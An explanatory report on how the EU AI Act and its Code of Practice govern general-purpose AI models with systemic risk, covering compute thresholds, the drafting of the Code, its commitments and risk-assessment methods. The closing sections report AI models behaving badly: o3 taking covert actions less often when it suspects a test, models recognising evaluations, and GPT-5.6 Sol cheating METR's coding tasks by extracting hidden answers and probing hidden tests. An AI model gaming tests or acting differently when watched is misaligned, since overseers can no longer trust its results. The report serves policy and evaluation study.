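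|---|---|---|
| Object checked | A system with an intended purpose, such as ranking job applicants | A model, and the risks from its development, release and use |
| Trigger | A use listed in Annex III, or AI in certain regulated products | High-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision |
| Who assesses | Usually the provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | The provider; the Commission can also run its own evaluation |
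| By what standard | Articles 9 to 15, with harmonised standards for the detail | Article 55, with the Code of Practice for the detail until a harmonised standard exists |
| Does release need approval? | Not for most Annex III systems; some systems need a notified body's certificate | No |
| Who supervises | Mostly national authorities | The Commission |
| Penalty | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; authorities can also order withdrawal | Fines of up to the same amounts; the Commission can also ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall |

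The legislators kept the division of labour from the product rules, and a harmonised standard would have the same legal effect for a model as for a product. Under both regimes, the maker is supposed to look for dangers first and the authority is supposed to check afterwards.

For general-purpose models, the EU's legislators dropped the declaration of conformity and the CE mark, which complete the procedure for a product. Article 3 of the AI Act defines both conformity assessment and the CE mark by reference to the requirements for high-risk systems, so neither exists for a model. The Act does not require the provider of a frontier model to sign a declaration before release that the model meets the law.

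The standard for an acceptable result also became vaguer. The CV tool's maker must at least test against thresholds set in advance, whereas Article 55 requires a model's provider to mitigate systemic risks without specifying to what level. A provider could find that its model helps attackers, add a filter that blocks half of the dangerous requests, and claim to have mitigated the risk. The Commission could respond that this is inadequate, but it would have to base its argument on the article's general wording.

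Some of this loss was unavoidable. A notified body can test whether a lift's brake holds because engineers agree on the load and on what counts as holding. There is no comparable agreement on what a model must be unable to do before it is safe to sell, so a certificate might give false comfort. The legislators could still have required a signed statement or a fixed waiting period before release, neither of which depends on a mature science of testing.

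The model rules are stricter about when developers must notify regulators. A frontier developer must notify the Commission while it is still planning or training the model, which gives the Commission time to ask questions before release. The CV tool's maker can finish its assessment before any authority learns that the tool exists.

### Is training compute a sensible trigger?

The first argument against a compute threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of hacking skill halves every year. If a model needs 4 × 10^25 operations today, an equally skilled one would need only 5 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, makes this easier because, under the guidelines, the small model's developer doesn't have to count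 the compute used to train the large one.

The 10^25-operation threshold also excludes compute spent when people use the model. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it works through a problem for a million tokens, trying and rejecting approaches, it needs a thousand times as many and may find a software flaw that the short answer missed. A model trained with less compute than the threshold can therefore perform like one above it.

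Over time the threshold will catch too many models as well as too few. As leading companies spend more on training, models far from the most advanced will pass 10^25. Recital 111, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *No 111*, calls the number an initial threshold and says it should change with improvements in algorithms and hardware, but not whether it should rise or fall. It should rise as the frontier moves if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, but fall as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model that can do a particular kind of damage. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, but a model that can be used to attack a hospital is no less harmful to the hospital because better models exist.

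Defenders of the threshold can accept most of this because they need the threshold only as a first filter. Its main advantage is that a company can calculate compute from its plans, before training begins, while a capability test requires at least a partly trained model. Compute is also harder to dispute than a test score, which depends on the choice of questions and on how hard the testers tried. Because large training runs are expensive, the threshold spares most small developers the cost of a full risk assessment. The guidelines call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when they explain the lower threshold of 10^23, but use it there because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

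The filter's two kinds of error have different remedies. A company whose ordinary model crosses the compute threshold can present its test results and ask the Commission to release it from the duties. This takes time and paperwork, but the company has a strong incentive to do it. The developer of a dangerous model below the threshold has no similar incentive to come forward. Developers must notify the Commission if a model has high-impact capabilities, but the guidelines say that, for now, only the compute thresholds trigger notification. The Commission or the Scientific Panel would have to discover the model's capabilities for themselves, and under the Annex XIII route the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

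The Commission could reduce this gap by adding capability tests to the criteria, as Article 51 allows. A model might then qualify by, for example, completing a set of attacks on practice networks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Such a rule would track the danger more closely, but it would also make classification depend on the quality of testing, which is usually done by the developer when a model is unreleased.

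## The Code of Practice as a standard agreed with developers

Article 55 leaves open which tests a provider must run and how much risk is too much. The legislators chose to settle this for general-purpose models through a code of practice, described in Article 56, rather than wait for harmonised standards, which would take longer.

### Why the Act left the detail to a code

Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed codes of practice for these models. Negotiators added them during the closed talks of late 2023, probably taking the idea from the French, German and Italian paper on codes of conduct. The codes were a practical solution because the duties for general-purpose models would begin just one year after the Act entered into force, and standards committees often need several years to agree on a text. Writing the detail into the Act itself would not have worked well either, since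 testing methods change within months and amending an EU regulation can take years.

Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, explain that a code must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and that the AI Office and the AI Board must ensure it does. Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by August, the Commission could write binding "common rules" itself. This gave companies a reason to take part, since they would probably have had less say over those rules.

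Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, calls the Code "a bridge, not a permanent foundation". A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would replace it, but that could take a long time. The Commission had not requested one when the experts finished the Code, and Christoph notes that the European standards committee works mainly on high-risk systems.

### What a signature is worth

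Following the Code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) traces the difference to Article 55(2), which lets providers rely on codes, and Article 40(1), which reserves the presumption for harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal.

The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose the Commission doubts that the maker of the hacking model did enough testing. If the company had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to start from the assumption that the testing met the law. If the company had followed the Code, it could offer this as evidence, but the Commission would still judge the case on its facts. The Code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

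Martino Lena writes that signing creates "a presumption of compliance", which overstates the legal effect but is closer to the practical one. The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. A signatory that follows the Code therefore probably has little to fear, although the Commission remains legally free to decide that it has not complied.

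Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has the same duties under the Act and must do more to show that it meets them. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough, for example through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission may also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU by a formal act. The AI Act does not specify the consequences, but it could be read to mean that providers could then no longer show compliance in any other way.

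### The drafting, from September 2024 to July 2025

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online meeting on 30 September 2024. By the end of the process, the European Commission counted more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and member states. They sent over 1,600 written submissions, and the organisers held 40 workshops.

The AI Office chose thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting as unpaid chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards, and how companies organise their risk management. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

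The chairs had more freedom than the head of a standards committee, who must find broad agreement among the members. They could keep a rule that most participants opposed. But the Code would have had little effect if the main developers had refused to sign it, and it also needed the approval of the AI Office and the AI Board.

| Version | Date | Form |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 36 pages of measures and sub-measures |
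| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 66 pages of commitments and measures, with performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Separate documents, with 16 commitments on systemic risk |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with ten commitments on systemic risk |

The final Code came more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties began. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes", and they named the provider workshops as one channel for further comments.

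Those workshops gave model providers dedicated meetings with the chairs, while other participants mostly met the chairs in four large plenary sessions where few people could speak. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, objected in spring 2025 that this gave the big technology companies privileged access. The computer scientist Bryson (2025), in *Feedback on version 3, GPAI Code of Practice*, reported a related worry that the process was a "Trojan Horse". Critics feared that regulatory amateurs, many with present or past jobs at companies hostile to EU digital rules, were bypassing the EU's normal procedures. Bryson did not show that any drafter had acted for a company.

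In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The Commission emphasised the number and variety of participants. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, went further, saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs" (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). She was recommending the Code to companies, but a critic could quote her remark as an admission that it was written to suit them.

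The Act gives providers a stronger role than civil society, which is defensible because only providers can sign the Code and they know the technology best. The chairs could also meet other groups that requested a meeting. But none of this explains why the chairs had to sign a declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's consent. Outsiders can compare the drafts, but they usually cannot trace a change to the company or group that asked for it.

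### The ten commitments

The Code's Transparency and Copyright chapters are for providers of all general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. Under its ten commitments, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set them out, a signatory must:

1. write, follow and update a Safety and Security Framework that describes how it manages systemic risk;
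2. identify each model's systemic risks and develop scenarios of how they could cause harm;
3. analyse each risk by gathering information, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of harm;
4. set criteria for acceptable risk and proceed only if the model meets them;
5. add safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them, such as filters on what the model will answer;
6. protect the model and its hardware against theft and unauthorised access, including by its own staff;
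7. send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on each model and keep it up to date;
8. decide who in the company is responsible for systemic risk and give them adequate resources;
9. track serious incidents and report them by fixed deadlines;
10. keep records for the AI Office and publish summaries where necessary.

The company developing the hacking model must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company must then complete a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market.

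The Model Report can arrive much later. It is due by release. However, if the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days afterwards. The AI Office may therefore not see the complete test results until the public is already using the model. For a company's most capable models, an updated report is normally due every six months.

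Commitment 9 sets specific deadlines for the Act's phrase "without undue delay". Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. These deadlines do not cover near misses. But if a near miss undermines the company's case that the model's risks are acceptable, the company must update its Model Report, so the AI Office should learn of it that way.

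Commitment 4 is the closest the Code comes to a limit on risk. The company must divide each main risk into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do. For hacking, the first tier might be finding known flaws in old software, the second breaking into a poorly defended practice network, and the third breaking into a well-defended one. At least one tier must be above the model's current ability. The company explains which safeguards each tier needs and leaves a safety margin for errors in its tests.

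But the company draws these lines itself. A competitor could put the well-defended network in its second tier and require much weaker safeguards there. Both companies must justify their choices to the AI Office, which can object that a tier is not "appropriate", but the Code contains no common threshold for settling the disagreement.

The security rules in Commitment 6 have a different weakness, which is that they do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can download. This is partly reasonable, because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. But it also means a company's duty to protect its model can disappear because a competitor released a better one for download.

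### Who in the company answers for the risk

A head of product with a launch date to meet may not be the best judge of whether the product is safe enough. Commitment 8 addresses this conflict by dividing responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The Code offers a model arrangement, and a company that adopts it, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have met this part of the commitment.

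| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model arrangement | What they might do about the hacking model |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body | Ask whether the company's process is good enough to catch the danger |
| Ownership | Executives who run research or product development | Arrange the safeguards and lead the response if criminals misuse the model |
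| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products | Carry out a risk assessment and challenge the product team's view |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Check whether staff followed the process and report to the board |

Banks divide the work in a similar way. The commitment also requires the company to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must also promote a "healthy risk culture". One sign of such a culture is that staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Another is that the company does not retaliate against employees who have good reason to report a systemic risk to the authorities and do so.

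The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study dated 28 October, sets out how providers should interpret the Code's rules on responsibility for risk. It focuses on the four responsibilities because it finds that they most need clarification. It examines the wording, context and purpose of the rules, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and uses the results to produce a list of priorities and a detailed checklist.

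The study could help the AI Office as well as companies. Providers must describe in their frameworks how responsibility is divided, so if the hacking model causes harm, an investigator can find out who should have examined the warning signs. But the checklist appeared almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The Code also does not require companies to give the chief risk officer a veto, so more senior executives could overrule the officer's objection to a release, as long as they could still justify the risk as acceptable.

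### Three points that changed between the drafts

The first draft treated six risks as systemic: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, the compulsory list had four entries. Automated AI research was no longer listed separately, and the drafters had moved discrimination, along with other threats to fundamental rights, to a second list of risks for companies to consider.

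The final Code keeps the four compulsory risks but partly reverses the move. Signatories must now also consider broader types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, decide which are systemic for their model, and describe this process to the AI Office. A company can still conclude that its model's bias is not a systemic risk, but only after considering whether it is.

The requirement for outside evaluation became firmer over successive drafts. In the first draft, companies were to enable independent assessment where appropriate. The third draft required an outside assessment before release, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that look for a qualified assessor and find none. The final Code keeps the requirement and both exceptions, but the requirement now covers only the evaluation of the model, not the whole risk assessment. A company that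 uses no outside evaluator must explain why in its Model Report. After release, companies must also give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe.

The publication requirements changed in the companies' favour during drafting. Under the first draft, companies were expected to publish their frameworks and reports with sensitive passages removed. Under the final Code, they publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company makes the first judgement about what is necessary. The AI Office still receives the full documents, so the change mainly affects journalists, researchers and competitors, who might have noticed a weak argument that the AI Office missed.

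### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that 26 companies were among the first signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral signed too. OpenAI said signing was part of its commitment to offer Europeans capable and secure models. Anthropic said the Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, which the company had long supported. Google hoped the Code would give Europeans access to good AI tools, but warned that parts of the Code and the Act could slow approvals, expose trade secrets or depart from EU copyright law.

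Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations. Each side has a point, since signing is voluntary, but the Code makes outside testing the default, which goes further than Article 55.

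By 9 September 2026 the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had shrunk to 21 names, plus xAI for its one chapter:

- AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Anthropic, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI;
- Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Google, IBM and LINAGORA;
- Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, OpenAI, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

The Commission gives no reasons for the missing names, although a signatory may withdraw at any time. The loss probably matters little for systemic risk, because the largest developers that signed in 2025 remain signatories. Meta is still absent, as are the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The number of frontier developers that have signed is more important, since many of the 21 companies are unlikely to have a model that carries systemic risk.

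### Should companies help write their own rules?

One reason to involve the companies is that they know how the models work. An official who had never worked on these models might not think to ask for the version with the fewest safeguards, or for the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. The Code gives outside evaluators access to both. This knowledge may have come from the companies or from the independent experts, several of whom had worked in industry.

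The argument from speed has better support. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, contrast the eleven months it took to produce the Code with the years that formal standards take. The committees working on high-risk systems, for example, needed more than three years to produce their first standard. An expert panel that never met the companies might have been as fast but would have had more trouble getting them to accept the result.

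The main American developers other than Meta signed at least the safety chapter within about three weeks, which suggests that the drafters had already dealt with the developers' most important objections. But companies also knew that refusing would bring more questions from the Commission, so their signatures do not prove that they liked the text. The concessions on publication did not persuade Meta to sign.

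The main argument against this method is that companies may set the standard at whatever level they already meet. The Code's glossary gives this some support by defining "best practice" as what is "accepted amongst providers" of models with systemic risk as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. If the leading companies all tested for hacking in the same inadequate way, their method could count as best practice. The Code reduces this danger by requiring "at least state-of-the-art" model evaluations, which should oblige a company to catch up when someone develops a better test. This requirement would help improve the tests, but it would not settle how much risk is acceptable after a model fails one.

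The changes between drafts only partly support the critics. If the companies had dictated the Code, the rule on outside evaluation would probably not have become firmer, because such evaluation takes up their time and gives outsiders access to their models. The shorter list of compulsory risks is ambiguous evidence, because it saves companies work but also fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. That definition covers risks tied to the most advanced capabilities, whereas much older programs can discriminate against job applicants. The change on publication is harder to defend. The first draft already allowed companies to remove sensitive passages, so replacing the documents with summaries mainly protected them from public criticism.

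The drafters also dropped the second draft's performance indicators, which might have made it easier to compare companies. Christoph argues for a common reporting format that would specify details such as which version of a model the testers used and what access they had. Martino Lena wants the next revision to include a public list of the points at which companies must explain their value judgements. Either proposal would let the AI Office see when one company accepts a risk that its competitors reject, though the office would still have to decide which of them is right.

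The AI Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It could use the review to propose common thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill at which every company must restrict access to a model. But signatories could decline to sign the revised Code if they found the thresholds too strict. In the meantime, a Signatory Taskforce chaired by the AI Office discusses how to apply the current Code.

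## What a systemic-risk assessment involves and what it can show

Signatories of the Code must complete a full risk assessment before they release a model with systemic risk, and repeat it if something undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. They also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set amount of training compute. The steps below follow the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. The example throughout is the hacking model, and its figures are invented.

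### Risks and scenarios

The company first lists the risks its model might pose. Four are on every signatory's list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, such as helping someone with little training to make a dangerous virus;
- loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, such as enabling unskilled people to carry out large, sophisticated attacks;
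- harmful manipulation, such as using personalised deception to change what large groups or powerful people believe.

For each risk, the company considers what the model can do, what it tends to do and how people will use it. The hacking model is good at finding software flaws, it tends to keep trying when an attack fails, and customers can connect it to tools that scan networks. All three make an attack more likely to succeed.

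The company then writes scenarios. In one, a criminal group with few technical skills pays for access and uses the model to break into hospital networks and encrypt patient files for ransom. In another, a skilled team working for a foreign government uses the model to attack a power grid more quickly. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so the company decides how many to write. If it considers only the government team, it may never measure how much the model helps beginners.

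### Evidence from outside and inside the model

Some of the evidence is about the world in which the model will be used. The company might read police reports on ransomware, interview hospital network administrators and check what other models on the market can do. A model that finds flaws quickly is more dangerous if hospitals take months to install security updates, but it adds less risk if criminals can already download a free model that does the same job.

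The company then runs model evaluations. A model that can answer written questions about hacking may not be able to carry out an attack, so the company builds two practice networks, one poorly defended and one well defended, and has the model attack both. It could also run an uplift study, in which one group of computing students attacks a network with the model's help and another group attacks it without that help. The Code also requires some open-ended testing, because a fixed list of tasks can reveal only the dangers its designers thought of.

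The evaluations must be rigorous in three ways. First, the results must be accurate for the test itself. For example, the solution must not have been in the training data. Second, the results must be a reasonable guide to what happens outside the test, so the company should document how its practice network differs from a real hospital's. Third, other researchers must be able to repeat the test and get consistent results.

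Adequate elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability, is often harder. The model may fail in one short attempt but succeed with a network scanner, notes on what it has already tried and ten times as much computation. Under the Code, testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario, and must give the model the tools that customers are likely to connect to it.

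The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight developers with these elicitation rules. It records, for example, flexible limits on how much text a model may produce during hacking tests, and a score that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Under that score, a model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts will be counted as solving the task 67% of the time, if the attempts are independent.

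The testing team also needs qualified testers and enough resources. A doctorate or three years' work in a relevant field indicates that a tester is qualified. The team should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power to repeat its runs, and engineers who can find bugs that lower the scores. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside testers may get much less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to NPR, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

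Even 20 days of testing may be short compared with the time an attacker has. In its rules on protecting models from theft, the Code describes a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. Five testers have 100 working days in a 20-day test, while ten criminals would have 600 in three months. The criminals might find a way of using the model that the testers had no time to try.

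### What no success in ten runs means

Suppose the hacking model attacks the well-defended network ten times and fails every time. A model that succeeds fairly often could produce the same result by chance. If its true success rate were 31%, it would have a 69% chance of failing each run and about a 2.5% chance (0.69^10) of failing all ten.

Statisticians conventionally use 95% confidence, which leaves 2.5% at each end of the range. The highest success rate compatible with n failures in n runs is then

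highest rate = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

This gives about 31% for ten runs and about 3.6% for a hundred. The last column of the table applies these rates to a hypothetical year in which criminals use the model against 200 similar hospital networks.

| Runs without a success | Highest compatible success rate | Break-ins in 200 attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 62 |
| 30 | 12% | 23 |
| 100 | 3.6% | 7 |
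| 1,000 | 0.37% | Fewer than 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but the company cannot infer that from the runs alone. An attacker who can try many times also needs only a low success rate. To bring the limit down to 1%, the company would need about 370 clean runs, which is feasible when each run takes minutes but expensive when each takes a day.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real attacks. A hundred runs against one practice network show little about a hospital with different software. Ten runs against each of ten networks would probably be more informative. The formula doesn't correct for poor elicitation either. If the testers never gave the model a scanner, a thousand failed runs show only that the model fails without one.

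### From test results to a decision

The company must now estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose all hundred of its runs against the well-defended network failed, and that it expects 200 attacks on hospitals, with each successful break-in costing €10 million. At the highest success rate compatible with those results, the attacks would cause about €72 million of damage. If the company had stopped after ten failed runs, the estimate would be about €620 million. The number of attacks and the cost of a break-in are guesses, so the company may prefer to give a range. The Code also allows an estimate in words, such as "moderate", which is harder to check later.

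The company compares the results with the tiers in its framework. The model broke into the poorly defended network in 34 of 100 runs, so it has reached the second tier. It has not reached the third, which is breaking into the well-defended network. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests advanced models, publishes a template that developers can adapt for their own tiers. In its sample wording for cyber offence, the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards once a model can autonomously carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

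A safety margin allows for errors in the assessment. The model may improve after the test, the testers may have missed its best performance, or criminals may get around the safeguards. If an attack on the well-defended network takes eight steps, the company could place the model in the third tier once it completes six of them. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

If the risk is unacceptable, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It might add a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks and then repeat the assessment. If the filter blocks 90% of malicious requests, a criminal who tries twenty rewordings of the same request would still have an 88% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each attempt is independent. The company could lower that chance by closing accounts after several blocked requests, and it would have to test this measure too.

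### The Model Report and the months after release

The company explains its decision to the AI Office in the Model Report. The company must justify accepting the risk and name the foreseeable conditions that would make it unacceptable. For the hacking model, one condition might be a customer connecting it to a tool that makes attacks much easier. The report also includes the test results, how testers drew out the model's abilities and scored the results, and a comparison of the risk with and without safeguards.

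The company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let the AI Office see what happened in a run instead of relying on a score. But if the model refused to cooperate in 10% of runs, there is a 59% chance that none of five samples would show it. The AI Office can ask for more, and the company must then supply a sufficiently large number.

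The report must also specify how the company intends the model to behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes that this specification include every detail that could significantly affect a systemic risk. By that standard, a specification with a rule against helping with cyberattacks should also state whether the model may write a working attack for someone who claims to be testing their own network.

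After release, the company watches for signs that its assessment was wrong. It might search known malware and public forums for traces of the model's output, or pay people who report weaknesses. If it plans a change that undermines its earlier justification for releasing the model, such as adding a powerful new tool, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before the change reaches customers.

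A company can assess a model less fully if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk, and must raise no materially different risk scenarios. This avoids repeating the whole procedure for a slightly smaller version. The earlier model need not have gone through the full procedure if it was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must know the earlier model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

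### Models that recognise a test

Every step after the evaluations assumes that the model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published evidence against this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Its rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model does not treat its situation as a test.

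More recent models recognise tests better. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which came from tests. It scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did best in its family.

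Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they regard their result as an upper bound on what models notice without prompting. They did not measure whether a model acts on what it notices. The public transcripts may also differ from a company's real traffic, and which model wrote a transcript substantially affected the answers. The scores therefore show that models can often tell a test from real use, but not how often they do so during an evaluation.

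The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that wrote that they were in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. The prompts themselves could explain this, since a crudely worded request for a bomb both looks like a test and deserves a refusal. However, the paper also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its compliance with harmful requests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding by Knecht and colleagues that writing about being in a test has little effect on how reasoning models behave.

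A model may detect that it is being tested without showing this in its written output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six openly available models for a signal that separated test questions from real conversations. They found one in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no written sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would show one. The models were much smaller than the leading ones, and the signal might partly reflect differences in style between test questions and ordinary chat. Still, the result suggests that evaluators cannot rule out test awareness just by reading a model's reasoning.

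If the hacking model recognizes that it is being tested, its results could mislead in either direction. The model might hold back and appear less capable than it is, or it might attack the practice network more readily than a real one because nobody would be hurt. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or adjust the model's internal signals so that it behaves as it would with real users. The second method requires access to the model's internals, which the Code says evaluators should have where appropriate. Heidari and colleagues note that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend, because the model so often wrote that it was in a test.

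### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

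The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what METR's hidden tests would check. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the runs with cheating.

| How METR scored runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
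|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaving them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

One reason to count cheating as failure is that the task was meant to measure a different skill. But finding a loophole in a test shows some skill at finding loopholes, which matters when the danger is hacking, so there is also a case for counting it as success. Leaving out the runs avoids the choice, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If a company had set a risk tier at 100 hours, the first two estimates would put the model below it and the third above it.

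METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework, because other test scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models. This is a reasonable inference, but OpenAI supplied the other scores, so the conclusion relied more on OpenAI's information than a clear result on METR's own test would have.

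### Tests that models outgrow

METR's test also shows how quickly models can exceed what an evaluation can measure. Its longest tasks take a person about a day, so it cannot reliably distinguish a model that can do a week's work from one that can do a month's. METR describes 270 hours as well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements. Similarly, once the hacking model breaks into the well-defended practice network every time, the company needs a harder network to find out how much more the model can do.

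Harder tests take time to build, and the methods are immature. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that safety benchmarks for the Code's four specified risks were still in development. It recommends using the most rigorous and expensive tests only where they are needed. NPR quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate who studies evaluation, as saying that tests are becoming less accurate as systems get more complex. A group of agents that exchange messages can behave in more ways than a single chatbot, so its test results vary more.

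The Code deals with this partly through forecasting. A company must estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far, which gives it a reason to build the next test early. It must also update the Model Report if new developments seriously undermine its earlier tests. These rules help only if the company forecasts well. If its models improve faster than expected, it may have to assess one with a test that is already too easy.

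### What imperfect tests are good for

Despite these problems, tests can still show that a model is capable, though they are worse at showing that it is safe. If the hacking model breaks into the well-defended network even once, by a method that would work outside the test, the company can no longer claim that the model lacks this ability. A regulator can therefore require stronger safeguards as soon as a model succeeds at a test, and treat a failure as weaker evidence.

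Some reassuring findings can also be meaningful. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. But it warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, neither bad nor good results would count strongly against the company's monitoring. Evaluators could make the argument easier to test by stating beforehand which results would change their minds.

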